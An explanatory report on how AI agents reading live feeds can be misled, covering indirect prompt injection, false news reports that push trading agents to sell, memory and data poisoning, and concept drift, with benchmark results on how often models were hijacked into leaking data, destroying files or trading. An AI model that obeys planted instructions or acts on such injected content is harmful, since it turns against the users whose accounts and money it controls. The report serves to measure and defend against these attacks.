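# Attack and drift risks for AI agents acting on live data streams

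## What are live data streams, and how can they mislead an agent?

A live data stream is data that keeps arriving, so its users have to act before anyone can check all of it. Common examples are news wires, share prices, web pages, incoming messages and sensor readings. An AI agent is a system that reads inputs like these, decides what to do and does it, for example by placing a trade or sending an email. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text, including the commands that operate other software.

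A live data stream can mislead an agent because someone has tampered with it, or because the world has changed and the agent's understanding of it is out of date. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change in the data concept drift, and they studied it long before LLM agents existed. An agent on a live feed faces both problems together. It should adjust to real changes but not to fake ones, so much depends on whether anyone can tell them apart in time.

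Such agents reached a mass market in 2026. OpenAI sells Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, names Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct as rivals. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes several uses that involve watching a feed, such as catching a rise in an internet bill, looking for apartments across websites, and noticing a price drop on a television the user bought. The brokerage Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes "Loops", which are standing instructions to check the market every morning and trade under set conditions, or to look for opportunities overnight. Customers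 of eToro, Public and Coinbase can connect their own agents.

### One cycle of a trading agent

A trading agent that reads the news is a simple example of the cycle. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built one in 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, to test how false reports affect it.

Suppose a headline arrives about a carmaker's recall. The software that gathers news picks it up from an outlet, a forum or a social network, typically without checking whether it is true, and copies it into the agent's context, the body of text that the model has before it when it answers. The context also holds a market snapshot (opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, the volume of trading, and indicators calculated from them), the agent's current holdings and the money it can spend. One call to the model turns all this into an order:

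π(m, x) = (a, q, tp, sl)

Here π is the agent, m the market snapshot and x the news text. On the right, a is the action (buy, sell or hold), q the number of shares, and tp and sl the prices at which a later order should take a profit or cut a loss. The order goes to the broker, and new prices and headlines start the next cycle. Some agents also save the headline, or a note about it, for later use.

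Robinhood's customers choose among much newer models than those Wang and Saxena tested, so the cycle is more likely to apply to them than any of the measured rates.

An agent's weak point is the moment when outside text enters its context. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks the sources of an agent's input by how much authority they should have, from highest to lowest: the developer, the operator who runs the service, the user, and the environment, which includes every web page and news item. Most agents do not enforce that order. Outside material usually enters the context without being marked as low-authority, and the model may treat it as authoritative. Chu traces every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to this fault.

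### Reading a stream and learning from it

An agent that only reads a stream does not change its model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Once a false headline drops out of the context, it no longer affects the agent, although any trade it caused still stands.

An agent that learns from the stream retains the effects of earlier data. In online learning, each new item or batch changes the agent's parameters. For example, a thermostat might keep an estimate of a room's usual temperature and move it a tenth of the way towards each new reading. If the estimate starts at 20 degrees, one false reading of 40 raises it to 22, and after ten correct readings of 20 it is still about 20.7. A thermostat that used only the current reading would have been wrong once. Larger steps would let the estimate follow a real cold spell sooner, but a single false reading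 would also move it further.

Memory is the other route, and it doesn't require changing the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In 2024 the system saved notes during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as a request to remember something. Since 2025 a background process has reviewed past chats and automatically selected what to keep, and later conversations start with the resulting memories. Users can read a summary of these memories and correct it. Such a system can behave differently next month because of something it took in today.

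Whether an agent has lasting memory determines when harm appears. An agent that only reads goes wrong immediately or later in the same session. Chu points out that with lasting memory, false content may enter in one session and cause harm in another, weeks later. Saving the content looks like ordinary note-taking, using it looks like ordinary recall, and neither session's record contains both events.

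### Four ways to be misled

Hidden instructions mislead an agent about its task. Someone puts a command in a web page or email that the agent will read, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is possible because an LLM receives both its instructions and the data it reads as text.

False information can mislead an agent even when the agent follows its instructions correctly. A trading agent, for example, is meant to act on news, so it may sell shares because of an invented report of a resignation. Wang and Saxena call this kind of attack information injection. They distinguish the control plane, the instructions that govern an agent, from the data plane, the information it acts on. A filter that searches for commands won't catch a false report in the data plane, because the report contains no commands. In Wang and Saxena's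 trading tests, false reports changed decisions far more often than planted commands did.

Poisoned learning can only affect an agent that learns. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model uses to update itself. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or hostile content into the agent's long-term memory. After either attack, the agent may mishandle genuine items.

Benign drift can happen without an attacker when information that was true when the system saved it goes out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who mentions being in Singapore and asks for a dinner recommendation. After the trip, the user asks for a takeaway at home, and an assistant with a stale memory suggests restaurants in Singapore.

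An event can move from one of these categories to another. A false report that prompts a bad trade is false evidence. If the agent also stores the report and consults it later, the report has poisoned its memory.

### The kinds of drift

Statisticians describe drift with two quantities. Let x be an input and y the correct answer to it. For a spam filter, x is a message and y is whether the user wants it. P(x) is the probability that a given kind of message arrives, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer once the message is known. Multiplied together they give the joint distribution:

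P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

Concept drift means that this distribution differs between one time and another. Either factor may have changed.

In virtual drift, only P(x) changes. Before a tax deadline, more mail comes from accountants, but the user's preferences stay the same. The old rule is still right, though the filter may make more mistakes if it has seen few such messages. In real drift, P(y|x) changes. Someone who has just bought a house no longer wants the property listings that were useful last month, so the right answer for the same text has changed.

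The kind of drift can depend on what the system records. If x consists only of the user's words, the request for a takeaway is a case of real drift, because the same words now have a different correct answer. If x also included the phone's location, the journey home would change only P(x). An attacker can cause either kind, so calling drift "real" does not imply that its cause was honest.

Drift also differs in its course over time.

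| Course | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new distribution replaces the old one at a single moment | A new sales tax raises a shop's prices overnight |
| Incremental | The data pass through intermediate states | An ageing bathroom scale reads a little heavier each month |
| Gradual | Old and new kinds of item alternate, and the new kind becomes more common | A café's customers switch from cash to cards |
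| Recurring | An earlier state returns | Household heating use rises every winter |

Incremental and gradual drift are easy to confuse. In incremental drift, readings pass through values between the old state and the new, as with the ageing scale, whereas in gradual drift each observation belongs to one state or the other and only the proportions change, as with payments at the café. If the café's switch begins at time t₁ and finishes at t₂, a simple model gives the chance that a payment at time t is of the new kind as (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁). If the switch takes 100 days, a quarter of payments would be by card on day 25.

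These definitions don't distinguish between causes of change. Adversarial drift, a change that someone makes in a stream to mislead the system, alters P(x) or P(y|x) just as a new tax or a cold winter does. A drift detector, which raises an alarm when recent data or errors differ from earlier ones, may therefore detect a change without identifying its cause. It may also detect nothing, because one false headline among a thousand true ones hardly alters either quantity, even though it can be enough to cause a bad trade.

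### What an attacker can do, and may want

Wang and Saxena deliberately chose a weak attacker, with only a public account on a platform such as X. The attacker knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions, has no access to its code, its training data or a broker, and cannot break into a news agency. A stronger attacker could achieve at least as much.

Someone who can alter a share of the data has more influence over a system that learns from it. For example, fake accounts might supply 2% of the ratings that a shop's recommendation system learns from. The size of the share matters a great deal, because a defence that fails when 20% of the data is false may work well when only 1% is.

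An attacker who takes control of a source also gains the trust that the source has already earned. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. According to Wang and Saxena, the companies in the S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

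Besides access, Chu classifies attackers by knowledge, from those who see only an agent's inputs and outputs to those who have the model itself, and by persistence, from a single attempt to a campaign over many sessions. A persistent attacker can adapt, revising attempts after seeing how the defence responds. Testing a defence against a fixed set of old attempts doesn't show whether it would stop an adaptive attacker.

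Chu sorts attackers' aims into the three traditional categories of computer security. An attack on confidentiality extracts private data, for instance from an assistant with access to someone's email. An attack on integrity makes the agent act against its user's wishes, and Chu finds this the dominant aim at every level of an agent's design. An attack on availability stops the agent from working. Against a system that learns from a stream, an attacker may fake a change so that the system discards a sound model, or may slow its response to a real change. In markets the motive can be profit, since anyone who has bet on a fall in prices gains when many agents sell.

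### Two rates and a small count

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that change the agent's behaviour. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items, or of harmless periods, that a monitor wrongly flags.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 genuine items and 10 fabricated ones in a day. Without a monitor, six of the fabrications change what the agent does, so the attack success rate is 6/10, or 60%. A monitor that holds back every item it flags catches nine of the fabrications but also stops 50 genuine items. The attack success rate is then at most 1/10, or 10%, and the false-positive rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. Even at this low false-positive rate, 50 of the 59 items held back are genuine, so the agent misses real news and a person who investigates the alarms mostly finds nothing wrong.

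A monitor that blocked everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero but make the agent useless, so Wang and Saxena want defenders to report attack success at a fixed false-positive rate. This matters especially for news, where convincing fakes show the same outward signs of credibility as genuine reports.

Studies define a successful attack differently. Wang and Saxena compared each decision with the one the agent made without the false item, and counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, so a cancelled purchase counts as much as a forced sale. Because LLMs can give different answers to the same input, Wang and Saxena also repeated the undisturbed decision 150 times, ten for each of 15 stocks. The decision never changed, so random variation does not explain their successes. The measure can also hide a weakness. When the agent already owned a stock, it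 decided to sell with or without the false item, so the success rate was zero. Wang and Saxena do not treat that as proof that the agent can resist the attack.

### Acting before the truth is known

Wang and Saxena estimate that news keeps its value to a trader for seconds to minutes, so their agent makes a single call to a fast model. Designs that call a model several times can take minutes to make each decision, and by then the price has moved. Checking a report also takes time. An agent that waits for a second outlet to confirm a story may be too late to profit from it, but without that check it will sometimes trade on a false story.

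Human review adds further delay. Robinhood gives each agent a separate account, lets customers cap the size of its trades, and offers an optional setting that makes the agent ask before it trades. That setting is poorly suited to a Loop that runs while the customer is asleep. Roberts reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on the platform in late September, when just over 150,000 customers had opened accounts through an earlier, more technical version of the service. If those accounts produced all the traffic, each averaged about 200 transactions a day, more than most people would want to approve one by one.

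Acting quickly also leaves an agent no chance to learn from others' mistakes. Wang and Saxena argue that when thousands of agents read the same feed and follow similar rules, one post can push many portfolios in the same direction at once.

Other tasks leave more time. The Dot that spots a cheaper television starts the refund request only after the user approves, and a few hours' delay does little harm. But a system that learns has another problem even when its actions can wait, because the correct answers often arrive long after the inputs. A bank may find out that a card payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it weeks later. Until then, its fraud model must either keep using older cases or update itself on unconfirmed answers.

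## How can instructions hidden in live content redirect an agent?

Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They showed that someone can steer a model without talking to it, by placing text where the model will read it during its ordinary work.

### Why the boundary is unreliable

When a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, the agent's context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the messages. All of this text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The result is usually a summary, but it can also be a command to send an email, which the software then carries out.

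This calculation has no separate place for commands. Developers mark where each part of the text begins and ends, and they train models to give the operator more authority than a web page. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and training only makes the model likely to follow them. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, so a database never runs a customer's name as a command. Today's language models have no equally strict separation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the vulnerability to this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in a single context.

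An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in outside text. Someone who asks an agent to deal with their email probably wants it to act on a colleague's request to move a meeting, and an agent that fills in a form has to follow the directions on the form. The agent therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's task, and an attacker can write an instruction that appears to serve it.

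The damage depends on what the agent can access and do. An agent that can both read private data and send messages is especially exposed, because a single hidden instruction can use both abilities. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one, without having to choose a victim.

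### Instructions already on the web

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how common such instructions are. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A search for 3,963 typical phrases produced 27,860 matches. After a partly manual review, they kept 12,075, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The rest, more than half of the matches, came from harmless text such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so a filter that blocked every page with a matching phrase would usually have been wrong.

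The researchers found another 3,312 confirmed instances through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. They searched those two sources specifically for injections, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are.

Website operators placed 81% of the instances found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that people or businesses had posted on someone else's platform, such as job adverts and product listings. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users, who most closely resemble the weak attacker in Wang and Saxena's trading study, who has only a public account.

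The instructions have several purposes, and some have more than one, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Intended effect |
|---|---:|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Mostly to make an AI system produce useless output |
| Data protection | 4,093 | To stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | To make an automated visitor reveal itself |
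| Unclear | 2,632 | To replace the agent's task, for no evident reason |
| Reputation | 1,521 | To win promotion, citations or favourable reviews |
| Data theft | 13 | To extract secrets or an agent's private instructions |

Sites use many of these instructions to defend against programs that copy their content. The instructions can also disrupt agents doing legitimate tasks, since one meant to corrupt a scraper's output may also corrupt a shopper's price comparison. Attempts at theft are rare, but they target customer-support agents, which may have access to customers' records and company systems.

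About 87% of instances are invisible to a person viewing the page normally, so a user who checks the agent's source may find nothing wrong with it.

Injections often stay in place for a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that earlier copy. But when Khodayari and colleagues revisited the 4,608 instances in ordinary page elements, about a third were gone, for example because a listing had expired. Because pages change, an agent that returns to one every hour can't assume that an earlier check still holds.

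The count is a reasonable lower limit for the public web, because the search looked for known phrases in text and could miss disguised wording, other languages and instructions inside images. Common Crawl covers little of what lies behind a login and contains no private email, so the study can't show how often attackers send instructions to inboxes or social media feeds, which are important sources for many agents. The number may be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

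### How often models followed them

To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct examples and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers read every response to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

Models followed hidden instructions most often, in 3.9% of trials, when they received the page as plain text with its structure removed. The rate was 1.1% with either the page's underlying code or a structured snapshot of the page as displayed, and 0.2% with the full response from the website. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8.0%, while the other groups of models ranged from 2.4% to 3.4% on the same input. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that structure helps a model recognise that an instruction is not part of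 the visible page.

Some of the low rates are partly due to failed trials. The longer forms exceeded some models' input limits, and 20.3% of trials with page code and 25.8% with full responses ended in errors. Excluding those trials raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, respectively. The snapshots are better evidence that structure helps, because only 3.5% of those trials failed and the models still obeyed hidden instructions much less often than with plain text. Developers of news agents who strip articles down to plain text may save money and time but remove a useful warning.

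Closed commercial models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for small open models. In six trials, however, a model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway, so an alert in an agent's output does not prove that the agent ignored the attack.

These trials tested one step of an agent's work. A summariser that changes its writing style has obeyed an instruction, but it has not taken a consequential action such as sending money. A full agent might resist such instructions better because of its other safeguards, or do worse because it works for longer and has more tools.

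### What developers report

Most of the instructions on the web are simple and repetitive, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. Developers test their models against much stronger attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models through the content they read. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026) describes one of these competitions. Gray Swan worked with AI developers and government testing institutes in Britain and the United States to build a benchmark from such attacks. In these attacks, people try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments.

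Anthropic reports its results in system cards, the testing documents it publishes with its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, covers a version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked well across different models. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

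| Model | Scenarios in the benchmark | One attempt | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 5's rate at fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% on the original benchmark to 4.8% on the larger one because the test had changed. The fair comparison for Fable 5.1's 1.0% on the larger benchmark is therefore 4.8%, and comparing it with 2.0% would underestimate the improvement.

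The protections also differed. Anthropic tested its models without additional safeguards for the first version. For the second, it again left out the safeguards against prompt injection but kept the classifiers that screen requests for misuse in areas such as hacking. When one of these classifiers flags a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, though it made little difference to the results on this benchmark. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. The gap between Claude and GPT models in the table may therefore partly reflect differences in protection as well as differences between the models.

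A model's average attack success rate can hide large differences between tasks. At fifteen attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and never when it used other software tools. For a user whose agent clicks through websites, the 4.1% figure is more relevant than the overall 1.0%.

According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. The 2.87% failure rate for indirect injection is close to the 3.1% that Gray Swan measured for GPT-5.6 Sol at one attempt in a different test. This doesn't show that the two models are equally robust, because the attacks and scoring may differ. OpenAI's own results more usefully show that GPT-6 Sol was much more vulnerable to injections in outside content than to direct ones.

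Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an upgrade from November, so even the Fable 5.1 results are for the previous version.

### From one attempt to many

A low rate for one attempt can become a substantial risk when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

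P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 5 on the original benchmark, p was 0.2%. Fifteen independent attempts would give 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give about 2.2%. The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 3.1% at one attempt would become about 38% over fifteen independent attempts, compared with the reported 20.0%.

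The likely explanation is that successes cluster in particular situations. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of success in one situation out of 30 and no chance in the other 29. Averaged over all 30, a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds about 2.0% of the time, which matches both of Opus 5's figures. Other patterns could match them too, but another of Anthropic's tests shows clustering directly. When Opus 5 operated a computer with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts) and no safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario out of 14.

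An older model shows the same pattern at much higher rates. VentureBeat reports that the first attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain long before then, so the attack evidently kept failing in some scenarios, though repeated attempts succeeded in most.

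A live feed lets an attacker try many times with little effort. Anyone can send another email or publish another post, and an agent that checks a source every few minutes will read it on its own. The items also arrive during different tasks, so an instruction that fails when the agent is comparing flights might succeed when it is paying a bill.

For that reason, clustering protects an agent on a varied feed less than the benchmark might suggest. Suppose Opus 5 reads one hostile item a day, each as strong as those in the original benchmark. If every item reached it in a new situation, the 0.2% average would apply each time, and the chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be 1 − 0.998³⁶⁵, or about 52%. If the agent stayed in one situation all year, the chance would be only about 3%, because 29 of the 30 situations in the example are completely safe. Real agents probably fall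 between these extremes. Most hostile items on the web are also far weaker than the benchmark's attacks, and an agent may go for weeks without reading one.

At a success rate of 0.2%, an email read by 1,000 agents would hijack two of them on average, whether or not the successes cluster. But if all 1,000 had the same set-up and task, the email in the example above would usually hijack none of them and occasionally about 60 at once.

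### Is the problem nearly solved?

In a test of agents that browse the web, Anthropic gave attackers ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against its successor, Opus 5, both with extended thinking. With a set of protections called auto mode, no attempt against Opus 5 succeeded. Auto mode checks incoming content for injected instructions and separately blocks actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. The site contrasted the result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

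Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is strong evidence of progress, but the true rate could still be above zero. If 2.3% of all comparable scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty. In a later version of the test with 110 scenarios, auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic explains that those attacks were first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't cover an adaptive attacker who has studied auto mode.

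Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, is a harder test. It improves its attacks by trying them on a set of scenarios, learning from the results and using advice from people. In coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against newer ones. The July card reports that attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with 7.03% and 23 scenarios for Opus 4.8.

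Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The next table shows Anthropic's results for models with extended thinking. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The safeguard in the last column is a probe that inspects content before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probe | Stronger attacker, no probe | Stronger attacker, with probe |
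|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |

The probe stopped most attempts against three of the four models, yet the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. For an agent that meets one hostile item, a fall from 90.93% to 18.21% is valuable. But the probe gave Opus 5 no lasting protection against an attacker with 200 tries, who eventually succeeded in all 40 scenarios. A good score against one attacker may also be a poor guide to how a model will do against the next. The difference between the second and third columns came from better attacks, not weaker models.

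Some of these failures came from a different safeguard, one meant to stop human misuse. The classifiers that look for hacking often mistook the coding tests for misuse and passed the work to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 received 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. In the later test, it answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, which helps explain why Opus 5's attack success rate in the table is higher than the 0.56% in its own card. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

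None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a hijacking, and every success by the stronger attacker came through the older model. However, the classifiers sent the most suspicious requests elsewhere, so Fable 5.1 may have faced easier attacks. The stronger attacker did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly.

Developers may turn off extended thinking to get faster answers in trading and other tasks where delay is expensive, but this can make an agent easier to attack. In the corrected computer-use test without probes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.57% of attempts without extended thinking and 0.18% with it. The earlier card had reported 0.39% without thinking, but Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the models to think. Thinking didn't help in every test, and Sonnet 5 did slightly better without it against the earlier coding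 attacker.

Anthropic regards the strongest coding test as a stress test rather than a forecast, because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how a particular agent is set up, and repeated failures may expose them. Both points are reasonable, but they apply less to popular agents on public feeds. An attacker can open an account with the same product to learn how it behaves, although they still won't know the victim's data and instructions. Failed attempts may also go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary posts unless someone looks for them.

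## What happens when the hostile content is a false report?

The false Associated Press tweet of April 2013 reported explosions and an injury to the president, but it contained no instructions. People and trading programs sold shares in response, briefly cutting an estimated $136 billion from the value of the S&P 500. Prices recovered soon after it became clear that the report was false. Wang and Saxena note that a human trading desk had three minutes to question the tweet, whereas an LLM agent may place its order before anyone looks.

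Information injection affects an agent in much the same way. If its owner has told it to sell when a company faces serious legal trouble, an agent that sells after a false report of an arrest is following its instructions. The owner can't forbid the agent to act on news, because acting on news is its job.

### How often false reports changed a trade

Wang and Saxena tested their small news-reading agent on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Amazon and ExxonMobil, and collected about 10,000 decisions. In each run, they gave the agent a stock's real market data, ordinary news and one hostile item. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's order differed at all from its usual one, which had stayed the same in all 150 repeats without a hostile item.

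The main comparison took 6,750 runs, 750 for each kind of content in this table.

| Hostile content | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| **False information, all kinds** | **61.7%** |
| One concrete false claim | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Claims about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| **Instructions, all kinds** | **13.8%** |
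| False claims of authority | 22.8% |
| Replacement instructions | 16.9% |
| Attempts to bypass trading rules | 8.9% |
| Attempts to misuse tools | 6.7% |

Wang and Saxena report success rates of 62% for false information and 14% for instructions, but they also give 16% for instructions. The agent had no tools, so attempts to make it misuse them could not work as intended. Excluding those attempts raises the average for instructions to 16.2%, which makes false information 3.8 times as successful as instructions instead of 4.5 times.

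The comparison is weaker evidence about prompt injection in general. Wang and Saxena used simple commands, so the low rate for instructions shows only that this agent resisted those commands. The trained attacker in Gray Swan's coding tests hijacked newer models far more often.

Most of the changes were large. Of the 2,730 successful attacks in the two groups, 95% switched the agent between buying, selling and holding. The other 5% changed the size of the order by at least 67 shares.

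The agent's decisions also tended to change in the direction the false report suggested. In a separate set of 990 runs, Wang and Saxena imitated types of event known to move share prices, and the attack changed the agent's decision in 543. The new decision matched the intended direction in 474 of those runs, or 87%. In another 60, false bad news made the agent cancel a planned purchase, which also served the attacker's purpose. The remaining nine went the opposite way.

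### Credibility and the agent's plans

Two short false claims changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repeats. Repeats on the same stock are not independent evidence, so Wang and Saxena count each stock once, giving 15 successes out of 15. With so few stocks, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%.

One of these claims depended on outward signs of credibility to succeed. When Wang and Saxena removed some of those signs and left the claim itself unchanged, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The test was small, with five runs on a single stock for each wording, but it suggests that the main results weren't just the effect of adding a block of text, since a similar block with fewer of those signs had no effect. Genuine breaking news carries the same signs, so an agent that ignored them would miss real events, and one that relies on the text alone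 can't tell which reports are true.

The agent checked which company a report was about but was less careful about whether the report was true. When a report about one company appeared among another company's news, it changed only 7% of decisions, mostly where the two businesses were related.

A single false claim succeeded in all 60 runs even when Wang and Saxena added up to 240 ordinary headlines to the news on three stocks. But those headlines were general market commentary, so the test doesn't show what would happen if other outlets contradicted the claim, as they did within minutes in 2013.

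The agent's existing plan mattered as much as the wording. False information succeeded 68% of the time on the ten stocks the agent had planned to leave alone, compared with 48% on the five it had planned to buy. The gap was much wider for one kind of false evidence, which succeeded 91% of the time in the first group and 12% in the second. That evidence could prompt a trade when the agent had not planned one, but it rarely outweighed genuine market data that already supported a purchase.

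The same mechanism helps explain why false good news worked better than comparable false bad news. An agent that owns no shares may buy in response to good news, but bad news often doesn't change its decision because it has nothing to sell. Part of the difference therefore comes from counting only changed decisions, since an agent could believe both reports equally and act on only one.

Even an ordinary preference setting, the agent's trading style, changed the risk. On five stocks, false reports succeeded 70% of the time when the agent had an aggressive style and 28% when it had a conservative one. The conservative agent's average was lower because it never changed its decision on the three stocks it had planned to leave alone. On the two it had planned to buy, it changed 70% of its decisions.

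### Do better models resist?

In the main tests, Wang and Saxena placed each false item at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. A real attacker would not add such a label, so they gave four models the same items both with the label and as ordinary headlines at the start of the news, running 108 trials in each condition.

| Model | Labelled item | Ordinary headline |
|---|---:|---:|
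| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only labelled items. The label and the position changed together, so the results can't separate their effects, but they show that a model's score can depend heavily on how testers present the material. Wang and Saxena used three stocks and the 12 items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so the range of 46–72% is not an estimate for false reports in general.

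Another test used labelled versions of five especially successful items on five stocks. GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 44% for GPT-4o, a larger model of the same generation. Concrete false claims succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-5 and 93% against GPT-4o, but invented indicators succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5 and never against GPT-4o. Splitting the decision among several agents helped in some arrangements but not in others.

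The GPT-5 results are already old, since OpenAI released the model in 2025. A companion study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), tested three newer low-cost models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and was shown a range of recent price movements, with or without a false report that regulators were investigating the company. With the report, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

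The report cited no source, so the newer models needed less persuasion than you might expect from the credibility test on GPT-4o-mini. But the tests also differ in other ways, since the agent in the newer one already owned shares and the baseline was what it did with them when no report appeared. Luna never traded without the report, so its 77% is easy to interpret, but DeepSeek sometimes sold after a large price drop even when there was no report.

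Wang and Saxena also replayed four historical hoaxes. All three models sold every time in response to a fake press release modelled on one that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96% in response to the 2013 Associated Press tweet, but Luna almost always held and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Luna was equally cautious about a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, on which DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 90%.

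Gemini's response to the tweet depended on whether it recognised the hoax. The 96% figure comes from a version that referred to the president by title. With Barack Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Remembering a famous hoax doesn't protect a model against a new one, so tests that use well-known examples may overestimate its judgement.

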